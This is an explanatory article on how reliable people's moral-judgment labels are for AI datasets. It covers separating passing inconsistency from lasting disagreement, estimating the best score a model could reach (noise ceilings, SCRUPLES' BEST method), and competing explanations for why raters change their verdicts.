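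Real estimates need some correction, because averages over a limited number of raters and cases contain noise of their own.

Someone who stopped at step 3 could easily mistake all 1.6 for personal opinion, when 0.7 of it, or about 44%, is passing.

The time between two answers affects which inconsistencies count as passing. If Ruth repeats the case ten minutes later, her bad night affects both answers, and its effect looks like a stable opinion. After a year, she may have changed her mind, which would look like occasion noise. A gap of a week or two is a reasonable compromise, but a researcher still has to state which gap the estimate refers to.

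### Three reliability figures from the same ratings

The invented dataset, with its variances of 2.0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, gives three quite different correlations, depending on which pairs of ratings the researcher compares:

| Comparison | What the two ratings have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two different raters, across many cases | The case (2.0 of 4.0) | 0.50 |
| One rater on two occasions, across many cases | The case, severity and personal difference (3.3 of 4.0) | 0.83 |
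| Many raters on two occasions, within one case | Severity and personal difference (1.3 of 2.0) | 0.65 |

The total in the last row is only 2.0 because everybody is judging the same case, so differences between cases can't contribute anything.

The first two rows assume that each case gets its own randomly chosen raters, as often happens in crowdsourcing. If the same two people judged every case, their overall severity would not affect the correlations, because adding a constant to a rater's scores leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlations would then be 2.0/3.6, or 0.56, between two raters, and 2.9/3.6, or 0.81, between one rater's first and repeat judgments.

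Most published retest figures for moral judgment are of the third kind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong got their overall figure of 0.66 by calculating a correlation across people for each of six dilemmas and averaging the results. This average can't be read as the reliability of a dataset of moral labels, because it doesn't measure how much the cases differ from each other, and those differences can greatly change a dataset's reliability.

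Suppose a developer adds kicking a dog, returning a lost wallet and other easy cases to the invented dataset, so that the variance between cases rises from 2.0 to 8.0. Two raters would now correlate at 8.0/10.0, or 0.80. If the developer keeps only cases that average close to the middle of the scale, and the variance falls to 0.5, they would correlate at 0.5/2.5, or 0.20. The correlation within a single case would be 0.65 throughout. (In reality people also waver less on easy cases, so the other variances would change too.)

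A rater's consistency on retest doesn't show how well the labels represent anyone else's judgments. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes retest reliability as an upper bound on how far raters can be expected to agree with each other. In the invented dataset, the bound is 0.83, and actual agreement between raters is far below it, because Ruth's severity and personal differences help her ratings match her own on retest but not those of other raters.

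### How much of the disagreement lasts?

Retesting people on the same case is the right way to separate passing inconsistency from lasting disagreement. When everyone judges the same case, any spread in their ratings is disagreement, and the correlation between occasions is the share of it that lasts. By this measure, about two thirds of the disagreement in the dilemma study remained a week later, and the other third was passing. The lasting two thirds combines severity with personal differences, because a single case isn't enough to tell whether Ruth is harsh about the shopper or about everyone.

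Yes-or-no labels need a slightly different calculation, which divides how often one person's two answers conflict by how often two people's answers do. If the two rates are equal, all the disagreement is passing. On the offensive posts that Abercrombie and colleagues retested after two weeks, people contradicted themselves 25.6% of the time and each other 31.7% of the time, so about 81% of the disagreement (25.6/31.7) was passing. On the hard kidney pairs, people contradict themselves roughly 20% of the time. Two people would conflict about 50% of the time on a pair that divides them almost evenly, so about 40% of the disagreement (20/50) would be passing.

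These shares are rough, because people may remember their first answers and the three studies differ in their cases, delays and response formats. Still, most people on each side of a split vote about a disputed post might change their answer within a month, so the split alone doesn't show that there are two groups with opposing views.

### One truth for everybody, or one for each rater?

A developer who has found lasting disagreement still has to decide whether to treat it as error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe two models of labelling that lead to different decisions.

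In the shared-truth model, each case has one correct label. Raters miss it because the case is confusing, because they have lasting tendencies such as strictness or lack of expertise, or because of occasion noise, such as being tired that day. In the individual-truth model, each rater has their own correct label, which combines a shared interpretation with a stable personal departure from it. If one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, one of them is wrong every time in the shared-truth model, but in the individual-truth model both are right whenever they report their own view. Occasion noise is an error in both models.

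Chew and colleagues have raters judge each other's labels to test whether disagreement in a dataset fits a model where some cases confuse everybody or one where people have different interpretations. If some cases confuse everybody, whether a judge accepts a label should depend mainly on the case. If interpretations differ, it should depend much more on who wrote the label and on which writer is paired with which judge, because raters who share an interpretation will accept each other's labels.

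They tried this on data unrelated to morality. Four people had read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and written explanations. Two months later, the same four people saw everyone's labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were, and judged whether each one made sense. They didn't label the sentences again. This is an easier test of consistency than a normal retest, because a person can accept an old answer when shown the reasoning and still give a different answer if asked afresh.

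A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The variances, on the scale that the statistical model uses, were:

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 |
| The pair of sentences | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| The writer of the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the individual-truth model describes the data better. That's hard to reconcile with their own test, under which the writer and the combination of writer and judge should matter much more than the sentences, because here they matter much less. The judge is the biggest source of variation, but mainly because some of the four judges accepted explanations more readily than others, which is closer to a difference in severity than to a different view of particular sentences. In four of the 16 combinations, people judged their own work, so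 some of the 0.23 could come from leniency toward themselves. Chew and colleagues caution that people may also agree because they share a bad habit, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences.

Their other main evidence is that the four people differed a lot in how often they rejected their own earlier labels, while which sentence they were judging made almost no difference. Chew and colleagues rightly interpret this as a sign of stable personal tendencies, but the tendency is to reject one's own answers. A person who often does that is inconsistent or self-critical, and doesn't necessarily hold an unusual view.

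They also report a small amount of situational noise, but nobody answered the same question twice. The two "trials" used to calculate that figure are two scores for one answer, the first for whether the label matched the consensus and the second for whether the explanation also made sense. Abercrombie and colleagues had people repeat this kind of sentence task after two weeks. Their raters contradicted themselves 27.4% of the time and each other 41.4% of the time, so about two thirds of the disagreement was passing inconsistency. The sentences were chosen for being contentious, and a different set might give a different result, but this is a better reason to doubt that most disagreement about sentences reflects settled interpretations.

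The distinction between the two models is still useful for moral labels, but applying it properly would require collecting actual repeat judgments from many more than four people.

### Mount Fuji and a batch of tweets

Two other labelling projects show how easily passing inconsistency and lasting disagreement get mixed up. In one, *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026), one of the researchers sorted webcam pictures of Mount Fuji into four classes, from a perfect view to an obscured one. About three months later, the same researcher labelled 232 of the pictures again and gave 54% of them a different label.

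Judging whether a mountain is behind a cloud involves no moral conviction, so a changed label isn't always a sign of deep ambivalence. But the 54% figure probably overstates how inconsistent the researcher was. The original labels had no class for unusable pictures, and only 161 of the 232 pictures got a visibility class both times. If the researcher marked the other 71 as unusable the second time, they account for more than half of the changes, and only about a third of the remaining 161 changed class.

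Most changes were also small. Of those 161 pictures, 94% stayed within one class of their original label, and 89% stayed on the same side of a split between good and poor views. Other people's labels matched the researcher's original ones on that split about 90% of the time, so there is no sign that the researcher agreed with the original labels more than other people did.

However, other people consistently disagreed with the researcher about the boundary between "cloudy" and "obscured". When the researcher had called a view "cloudy", they called it "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. This happened in every session, which suggests that they drew the line in a different place. A single agreement figure would combine this disagreement with the researcher's own inconsistency.

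The other project involved three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found that the students agreed much more when they happened to label a tweet at about the same time:

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
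|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This looks like occasion noise, but ordinary occasion noise affects each rater separately, and something has to affect all the raters together to produce this. If Ruth slept badly and her neighbour had a row with his brother, working at the same minute doesn't make their moods any more alike.

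Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. Another possibility is that they coordinated. The students typically spent 9 to 20 seconds on a tweet, so staying within a minute of each other meant being at most about three to seven tweets apart, for 901 tweets. That would be natural if they were sitting in the same room, where they could also discuss difficult tweets. According to the paper, they worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, and nothing in it proves otherwise. But a kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task that produced well over a thousand disagreements between "negative" and "neutral".

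The effect of timing is also hard to separate from other changes during the project. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while the students' deadlines approached and two of them started giving longer runs of the same label. The students also spread the later batches over more days. Getting raters to work at the same time might improve their concentration, or it might only make them copy each other's mistakes. To find out, each student would have to label some of the same tweets again, alone.

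### The missing study of moral ratings

No published study appears to have measured all four parts in people's moral ratings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses repeated answers to break down moral verdicts, but the answers come from language models.

In the closest study of people, *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) asked 836 people in four countries how much moral concern various humans, animals and other entities deserve. The entity, the person judging, and the combination of the two each explained a substantial amount of the variation, and the combination explained as much as either of the others. This suggests that stable personal differences could be large, since one person may care about pigs but not trees, while another cares about trees but not pigs. But unless the same people rate the same entities again,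 the combination also includes occasion noise, like the 1.6 in the invented dataset.

Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, gave students the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one session of about 25 minutes. They used a slider instead of numbered options so that students couldn't easily reproduce their answers from memory. After exclusions, 66 students remained. Answers varied much more between students than within one student. We'd expect that over 25 minutes, and it doesn't show how much one student's answers would vary over a week.

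In the best-fitting model, each student's answers about harm and fairness varied together from one occasion to the next, and answers about loyalty, authority and purity varied together separately. The difference in fit was small, but if the pattern is real, occasion noise is partly shared across related questions. Ruth might be stricter about a whole group of cases on one day. The simple sum at the start of this section would miss this because it treats occasion noise as separate for every case. A researcher who collected all of Ruth's labels in one sitting could then wrongly conclude that she is strict in general.

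Developers usually can't fill the gap with data they already have. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. When someone does, the two ratings can differ widely. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

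If a dataset has no repeated ratings, a partial alternative is to test whether a rater's departures from the average are predictable. Nobody can predict from Ruth's other answers that she will sleep badly, so if those answers help to predict her rating of a new case, they must reflect something more lasting. Higashi (2026) did this test for faces and art in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*. Knowing 20 of a person's face ratings raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of the remaining faces from 0.59 to 0.62, and the improvement was about three times as large for artworks. A rater's general severity can't explain the improvement, because it doesn't affect a correlation.

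This method gives only a lower limit on lasting disagreement. It could show that Ruth is always hard on dishonesty, but not that she has strong feelings about tills, unless several other cases involve a till. And if she gave all her answers on one bad afternoon, even a predictable pattern might be gone the next day.

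## What is the best score a model could reach on unreliable moral labels?

Even an ideal model would get part of an unreliable test set wrong. If two raters agree on 69% of yes-or-no cases, the best expected accuracy against a randomly chosen rater is between 69% and 81%, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in some cases or spread over all of them.

The noise ceiling is the expected score of a model that correctly predicts how raters in general judge each case, but can't predict the effect of one rater's bad night or unusual view. If people give the shopper with the extra ten pounds an average of 4 out of 7, such a model would predict a 4, even when the label in the test set came from Ruth, who gave her a 6.

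### Graded ratings

For this purpose, everything in a rating except the case average counts as noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between case averages. In the invented dataset, that share was 2.0 out of 4.0, or 0.50.

An ideal model predicts the case average every time. To find its correlation with single ratings, divide the covariance (how far the two vary together) by the product of their standard deviations. The noise is unrelated to the case averages, so the covariance is simply the variance of the averages:

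2.0 / (√2.0 × √4.0) = √0.50 = 0.71

The highest correlation a model can reach with a label is the square root of the label's reliability. Noise in the labels shrinks any model's correlation by that same factor, an effect psychologists call attenuation. A model that correlates at 0.80 with the true case averages would correlate at only 0.57 with single ratings.

Averaging the ratings of several people raises the ceiling, because the average of k ratings has only 1/k of the noise variance. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

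reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five raters and r = 0.50, this is 2.5/3, or 0.83, so the ceiling is √0.83, or 0.91. The next table also shows the ceilings for r = 0.20, the reliability of the invented ratings when the developer keeps only contested cases.

| Raters averaged | Ceiling if r = 0.50 | Ceiling if r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
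| 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A study of street safety lets us check the formula on real data. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people in Huddersfield how safe they would feel in 494 street scenes, and collected an average of 7.4 ratings per image. They reported a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating and a ceiling of 0.737. The formula gives a reliability of 0.54 for the averaged ratings and a ceiling of 0.736, which matches theirs. However, they also reported a reliability of 0.525 for the averaged ratings, which would give a ceiling of 0.725 (its square root), so one of their figures is slightly off.

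Their model's correlation with the ratings was only 0.262, and a version that did 44% better on a benchmark reached 0.250. The researchers suggest that a shared external constraint may limit both versions. Disagreement between raters can't be that constraint, because both correlations are only about a third of the ceiling.

### Why a model can beat a person

In the invented dataset, two raters correlate with each other at 0.50, but the ideal model correlates with each of them at 0.71. The model's correlation is higher because it adds no noise of its own, as a second rater would.

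*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two reference points, one for a typical person and one for an ideal model. With a reliability of 0.50, a typical person would correlate at 0.65 with the average of five other people, and an ideal model at 0.91. A model that scores 0.80 does better than a typical person but still has room to improve. When the test set is small, chance can push a measured score slightly above either reference point.

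People have often treated agreement between raters as the limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this idea by simulating two raters who answer partly at random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of the raters' labels and tested it on 100 new cases. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. The model scored 0.67 against the raters, higher than the 0.58 the raters scored against each other.

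The two simulated raters had identical tendencies, so the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice. A model can predict Ruth's next answer better than her last answer does, because it can learn what she usually says. In further simulations, this advantage disappeared when the model did not have enough of the information the raters used.

### Yes-or-no labels

For yes-or-no labels, the rate at which raters agree gives a range for the best score a model could reach. If a share m of raters gives the more common answer on a case, an ideal model gives that answer too and matches a random rater with probability m. Two random raters match each other with probability m² + (1 − m)².

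The model always does at least as well as the raters do with each other. Since 1 − m can't be larger than m:

m² + (1 − m)² ≤ m² + m(1 − m) = m

This holds for every case, so the ceiling for the whole dataset can't be lower than the average agreement rate, A.

The upper limit comes from solving the agreement formula for m. If two raters agree on a case with probability a, then:

m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

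If people agree equally often on every case, this formula with a = A gives the ceiling. If agreement varies between cases, the ceiling is lower, because m rises more and more slowly as agreement increases, so the average of m across cases is less than the value of m at the average agreement. The ceiling is between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

When A is 0.69, the ceiling is between 69% and 81%. It is 81%, or (1 + √0.38) / 2, if every case splits people 81 to 19. It is 69% if 38% of the cases are unanimous and the rest are even splits, where no model can do better than chance. For the disputed offensive posts that Abercrombie and colleagues retested, pairs of raters agreed 68.3% of the time, so the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

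### SCRUPLES and its ceiling

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) contains the best-known attempt to calculate the best score a model could reach on moral labels. One of the two parts of its dataset, the anecdotes, consists of 32,766 posts from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used, with 626,714 verdicts taken from the comments. Half of the posts have eight verdicts or fewer. Each verdict says that the poster was wrong, the other person was wrong, everybody was wrong, nobody was wrong, or more information is needed. In one anecdote, the poster shuts the door on a salesperson before he can speak, and all seven commenters say the salesperson was in the wrong.

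The dilemmas are 10,000 pairs of short actions drawn from the anecdotes. Crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair, such as asking a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. (All five chose the library.)

Lourie and colleagues wanted the score of an ideal model that knows what share of the community would give each verdict. Nobody knows those shares exactly, so their method, called BEST, estimates the score in five steps:

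1. Use the votes on all the cases to estimate how divided cases tend to be. This gives a starting assumption, in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of shares are.
2. Combine that assumption with the votes on each case to get a range of plausible shares for the case.
3. Draw one set of shares at random from each range, and let the ideal model predict the most common verdict in it.
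4. Score those predictions against the recorded labels.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

Suppose there are only two verdicts, and the starting assumption counts as one vote for each. The table shows the result BEST would give for eight votes on a case.

| Votes | Estimated share behind the winning verdict | Chance that the true majority favours the other verdict |
|---|---|---|
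| 8 to 0 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 6 to 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 to 3 | 60% | 25% |

If a test set contained equal numbers of these three cases, BEST would estimate the highest achievable accuracy at about 88%. The ideal model would lose points when the eight voters happened to disagree with the wider community.

The published results use macro F1, which calculates F1 for each verdict separately and then averages, so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones:

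| | Best 2020 model | People | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 0.305 | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Dilemmas | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

On the anecdotes, a model could beat people by 0.2 without passing the ceiling, because the ideal model always predicts the most popular verdict, while a person gives their own, which may be unusual. Lourie and colleagues call human performance "misleadingly low" as a target for divisive tasks.

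0.707 isn't quite a hard limit because, as Lourie and colleagues note, predicting the most common verdict isn't the best strategy for every metric. A model might raise its macro F1 by guessing rare verdicts more often.

BEST also assumes that votes are independent. In simulations with independent votes, its estimate came within 1% of the correct macro F1 for data like the anecdotes, and within about 3% with only three votes per case. But people on the forum can read other comments before they write their own. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of other people's votes on judgments of 135 dilemmas from the same forum. Learning how the votes had split increased the share of verdicts that people changed or became less confident in, from 5.3% to 15.9%. If commenters partly follow each other, eight votes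 contain less evidence than BEST assumes, and its ceiling is probably too high.

### How close have newer models come?

Language models have improved a lot since 2020, but the newer scores are hard to compare with the ceiling. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the anecdotes, using ten kinds of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an accuracy of 0.656 and a weighted F1 of 0.680. Weighted F1 counts each verdict in proportion to how common it is, so it is usually higher than macro F1 when models do worse on the rare verdicts. The 0.680 therefore can't be compared with the 0.707.

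Always answering that the other person was wrong would have been slightly more accurate than Claude, if Thomas and colleagues' sample had a similar mix of labels to the original test set. In that test set, a baseline that always gave this answer got a macro F1 of 0.161, which is possible only if about 67% of the cases had that label. Claude still did more than repeat the most common label, since that would give a weighted F1 of only about 0.54. Its accuracy fell to 0.333 with the worst prompts, so these scores partly measure the prompt. On ETHICS, which excludes contested cases, GPT-4.1 reached 96%.

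Another test compares models with soft labels, which record the share of people who gave each answer. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, asking each model for as many verdicts as people had given. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the human share by 0.25 on average. The models did well when people agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, the gap was 0.34, and a panel of several models only reduced it to about 0.3.

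Noise explains only a small part of this. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts, so on an even split, a model that imitated the community perfectly would still miss by about 0.1 by chance. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, which works well for matching a majority label but poorly for matching a soft one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models read rewritten versions of the dilemmas, while people had judged the originals.

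### Three raters are too few to find the ceiling

With only a few raters per case, people look more united than they are. If a case divides the public evenly between two answers, at least two of three raters will still agree. All three will agree a quarter of the time, so the majority's average share is 75%. A researcher who treated the raters' shares as the public's would conclude that an ideal model could match 75% of people on this case, when the true figure is 50%.

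| Raters per case | Apparent ceiling, true split 50–50 | Apparent ceiling, true split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |
| 50 | 56% | 80% |

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much this matters in a dataset of emotions in online comments, with an average of 3.4 raters per comment. The estimated unavoidable error was 25.8% using the uncorrected shares and 39.1% after a standard correction for small samples. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error of 38.8%, so it had plenty of room to improve by the first estimate but had already reached the ceiling by the second. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

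Inoshita also found that a single Dirichlet distribution, which BEST uses as its starting assumption, fits a mixture of near-unanimous and evenly split cases poorly. Lourie and colleagues had simulated a more complicated mixture and found an error of only about 1%. These results are compatible, because the starting assumption matters less when a case has many votes, but they suggest caution about using BEST on datasets with three raters per case.

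The range based on pairwise agreement avoids this bias, since two raters are enough to estimate how often two raters agree. But the range is wide, and a third rater doesn't narrow it. For the 100 everyday dilemmas that three people judged, the ceiling would be 80% if every dilemma split people 80 to 20, but 68% if people were unanimous on some dilemmas and evenly split on the rest. The developer needs at least four raters per case, and preferably many more, to tell these two possibilities apart.

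### Whose answer is the model predicting?

The same case can have a very low ceiling or a very high one, depending on the target. For the hard kidney pair that divided participants 53 to 47, the best expected accuracy would be:

| What the model has to predict | Best expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer of a random participant | 53% |
| The answer of a known participant | 86% to 88% |
| The majority answer of 101 participants | 73% |
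| The majority answer of 1,001 participants | 97% |

A model of a known participant can learn that person's lasting views, so only occasion noise limits its score. Here, that limit is people's average stability on the hard pairs. A large crowd's majority is predictable because individual differences mostly cancel out. Both figures are high, but neither shows that people agree about the patients.

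The yes-or-no formula also works for a known rater if self-agreement replaces agreement between raters. People repeated 74.4% of their labels on the offensive posts, so a model with information about each rater's habits could score between 74% and 85%, compared with 68% to 80% for a model without it. Developers can seldom do this calculation because few studies of language data report self-agreement.

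### What would reaching the ceiling mean?

A model that reaches the ceiling predicts the labels as well as possible, but its verdicts can still be morally wrong. If 80% of raters approve of an act that is wrong, the model will approve of it too. A model that correctly disapproved would match only 20% of the raters on that case. The ceiling also applies only to labels from similar raters following the same instructions.

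It depends on the wording as well. When every rater answers the same question, any effect of the wording on a particular case is the same for all of them, so it becomes part of the case average and looks like signal. Suppose that 0.5 of the 2.0 in the invented dataset comes from the word "permissible", which makes raters harsher on cases that involve breaking a rule. A second dataset asks about the same cases using "wrong", and has the same variances but a separate wording effect of its own. These are the correlations that two models would get with single ratings:

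| What the model has learned | "Permissible" labels | "Wrong" labels |
|---|---|---|
| The case averages, including the effect of "permissible" | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Only what the two wordings have in common | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A developer with only the "permissible" labels would conclude that the first model was perfect and the second could improve. More raters wouldn't correct this conclusion, because they would all be answering the same question.

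## Is an inconsistent verdict an error or a sign of a divided mind?

An inconsistent verdict can be an error or a sign of a divided mind, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Some answers change because people were careless, and a few probably change because people reasoned their way to a different view. But many people keep changing their answers on hard cases even when they take their time, which suggests that they are undecided or that people's choices are partly random.

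Suppose Ruth says on Monday that it was wrong for the shopper to keep the extra ten pounds, and on Friday that it wasn't. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to explain similar changes in people's answers about government policy. Their explanations also apply to moral verdicts, although most of their evidence is about policies and elections.

### Four explanations for one changed answer

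Ruth may have always thought that keeping the money was wrong, but misread the question or clicked the wrong button on Friday. She could also have answered inconsistently without being careless. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe the political scientist Christopher Achen's view that people's attitudes are very stable, but that survey questions are vague because all language is. If Ruth isn't sure whether "wrong" covers petty dishonesty, she could give two different answers without changing her opinion.

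A person who gives inconsistent verdicts may have no view on the question. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on major political issues but choose an answer anyway to oblige the interviewer. He called these answers non-attitudes. His evidence came from Americans who answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. Answers from the first interview also predicted those from the third as well as answers from the second did. If opinions had been drifting gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and most of the others answered at random.

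Pierce and Rose (1974) reanalysed the same interviews and disagreed. They argued that a person's answers can vary over time even when the person has an attitude and the variation isn't random. Non-attitudes seem unlikely in the shopper case, since nearly everybody has handled change. They are more plausible in the kidney patient case, because few people have considered whether obesity should count against someone on a waiting list.

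Ruth may instead be ambivalent, with reasons on both sides, and answer from whichever come to mind. Or she may have changed her mind for a reason. If, for example, a friend persuaded her on Wednesday that counting the change is the shop's job, both labels accurately record what she thought at the time.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

The best-known account of ambivalence is Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They assume that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, and that chance partly determines which reasons come to mind, though recent thoughts are more likely to. In their account, people answer by averaging the reasons they have thought of.

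Suppose 80% of Ruth's thoughts about the shopper support a verdict of "wrong". If one thought comes to mind each time she is asked, she will say "wrong" 80% of the time. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she will say it 90% of the time, and with five, 94%. But if her thoughts are evenly divided, the figure stays at 50% however many she considers. Thinking harder should therefore make verdicts more consistent for people who lean clearly one way, but not for those who are evenly divided.

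Zaller and Feldman used interviews with 457 Americans, 360 of whom answered the same questions again a month later. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Another person gave much the same reasons for and against in both interviews but changed her answer.

About two-thirds of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue over the two interviews. This table shows how often people repeated their answer, among those who explained it immediately after giving it:

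| Reasons given over both interviews | Job guarantees | Government services | Aid to Black Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50% | 59% | 57% |
| All on one side | 91% | 87% | 96% |

The pattern is what the theory predicts, although each figure in the top row comes from 11 people or fewer. It could also arise if the answers produced the reasons. People tend to defend an answer they have just given, so someone who answered at random and happened to change sides would give reasons for both. The pattern was weaker when people gave their reasons before answering: 54% to 63% of those with evenly split reasons repeated their answer, compared with 73% to 88% of those whose reasons were all on one side. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker pattern to mistakes in classifying the remarks.

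They also found that conflicting reasons within a single interview barely predicted whether a person would change their answer. They infer that people often don't notice their conflict when they answer. That fits the teacher, who seemed sure both times. But it also makes ambivalence harder to detect, because an ambivalent person may not feel torn.

### What should each explanation predict?

In their simplest forms, the four explanations make different predictions:

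| Explanation | Where answers change | Time and attention | Confidence and skipping | Later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Evenly across cases | Fewer changes with more care | Confident, seldom skips | Return to the fixed view |
| No view | Unfamiliar cases | Care makes little difference | Unsure, skips if allowed | Random |
| Ambivalence | Cases with strong reasons on both sides | Slow answers | Torn, skips if allowed | Vary around a stable leaning |
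| Reasoned change | Cases the person has reconsidered | Changes follow reflection | Confident in the new view | Keep to the new view |

Attention clearly affects how consistently people answer. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Most of the questions were choices between two invented political candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. Those who spent about two seconds on the question changed it half the time, as they would if they answered at random. The rate fell to 22% for people who spent ten seconds, and taking longer made no further difference. Randomly assigned time limits had a similar effect, with about 50% changing their answer when they had two seconds and 26% when they had six.

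Haste therefore causes some changes, but it can't explain why more than a fifth of unhurried people contradicted themselves within minutes. Few of them could have found a new argument in that time. Vague questions don't seem to be the main cause either, since improving the wording of four survey questions made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers.

The effect of difficulty looks like better evidence for ambivalence, but slips can also produce it. In the kidney studies, people wavered most on pairs that were close calls for them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just "random noise". But if Ruth has a fixed view close to the line between "wrong" and "not wrong", slightly misjudging it can change her yes-or-no label. Only slips unrelated to the scale, such as clicking the wrong button, would be equally common on easy and hard pairs.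 Such accidents must be rare, because people hardly ever changed their answers to the easy pairs that Boerstler and colleagues repeated.

Response times can suggest either error or a divided mind. Boerstler and colleagues' participants took longer when they gave a different answer from their usual one on a hard pair, which fits hesitation better than haste. Jenke and King found that answers were less stable on questions that took longer on average, but that on any one question, the people who answered very quickly were the least stable. A slow average can mean that a case is hard, while a rater who answers very quickly may not have read it.

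The same study can include both hesitant and careless people. Among Keswani and colleagues' participants who gave inconsistent answers to the repeated pairs, those who also kept changing how they weighed the patients against each other responded faster than those who didn't.

The skip option gives the most direct evidence that some people feel divided. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's experiments, people who skipped a dilemma with conflicting considerations were usually more torn than confident. Nobody has tested whether the people who skip a case are also the ones who would change their verdict on it a week later. The teacher probably wouldn't have skipped in either interview. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't measure confidence in their dilemma study, but they recommend measuring it with each verdict in future retests.

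### Is choice itself random?

Jenke and King propose another explanation, that some randomness is a normal part of how people decide. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better than candidate B, and asked them to vote in contests for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of a good result, but 45% of people didn't do this. Many seem to have matched their choices to the odds, choosing A about three-quarters of the time.

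If Ruth did the same with moral verdicts, she could be fairly sure that the shopper did wrong and still sometimes say that the shopper didn't. The parallel with the experiment is imperfect, because people who make four similar choices in a row may spread their votes on purpose, while a rater who sees a case again a week later may not remember her first answer.

Jenke and King also tested Zaller and Feldman's account by asking the same introductory question before both versions of a repeated question. Some of these introductory questions suggested that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. If people answer from whatever is on their minds, prompting the same thought both times should make them more consistent, but it made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that one recent thought usually decides the answer. It is weaker evidence against ambivalence in general,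 because a person's other thoughts could still vary.

### Why a third answer doesn't settle it

Most of the reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study didn't last into the third round, which suggests that only a minority were reasoned changes of mind. But a third verdict can't separate slips, non-attitudes and ambivalence from each other.

Say that Ruth has a 70% chance of saying "wrong" on every occasion, for whatever reason. If she changes her answer between the first two rounds, she is equally likely to have gone from "wrong" to "not wrong" or the other way, since each has a chance of 0.7 × 0.3. In the first case she has a 70% chance of switching back in the third round, and in the second case a 30% chance. On average, that is 50%. The result is the same for any starting chance p:

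(p(1 − p) × p + (1 − p)p × (1 − p)) / 2p(1 − p) = 1/2

So we would expect half of the people who switch once to switch again, whether they misreport a fixed view, toss a coin or draw on conflicting thoughts. Only lasting changes of mind would bring the share below half.

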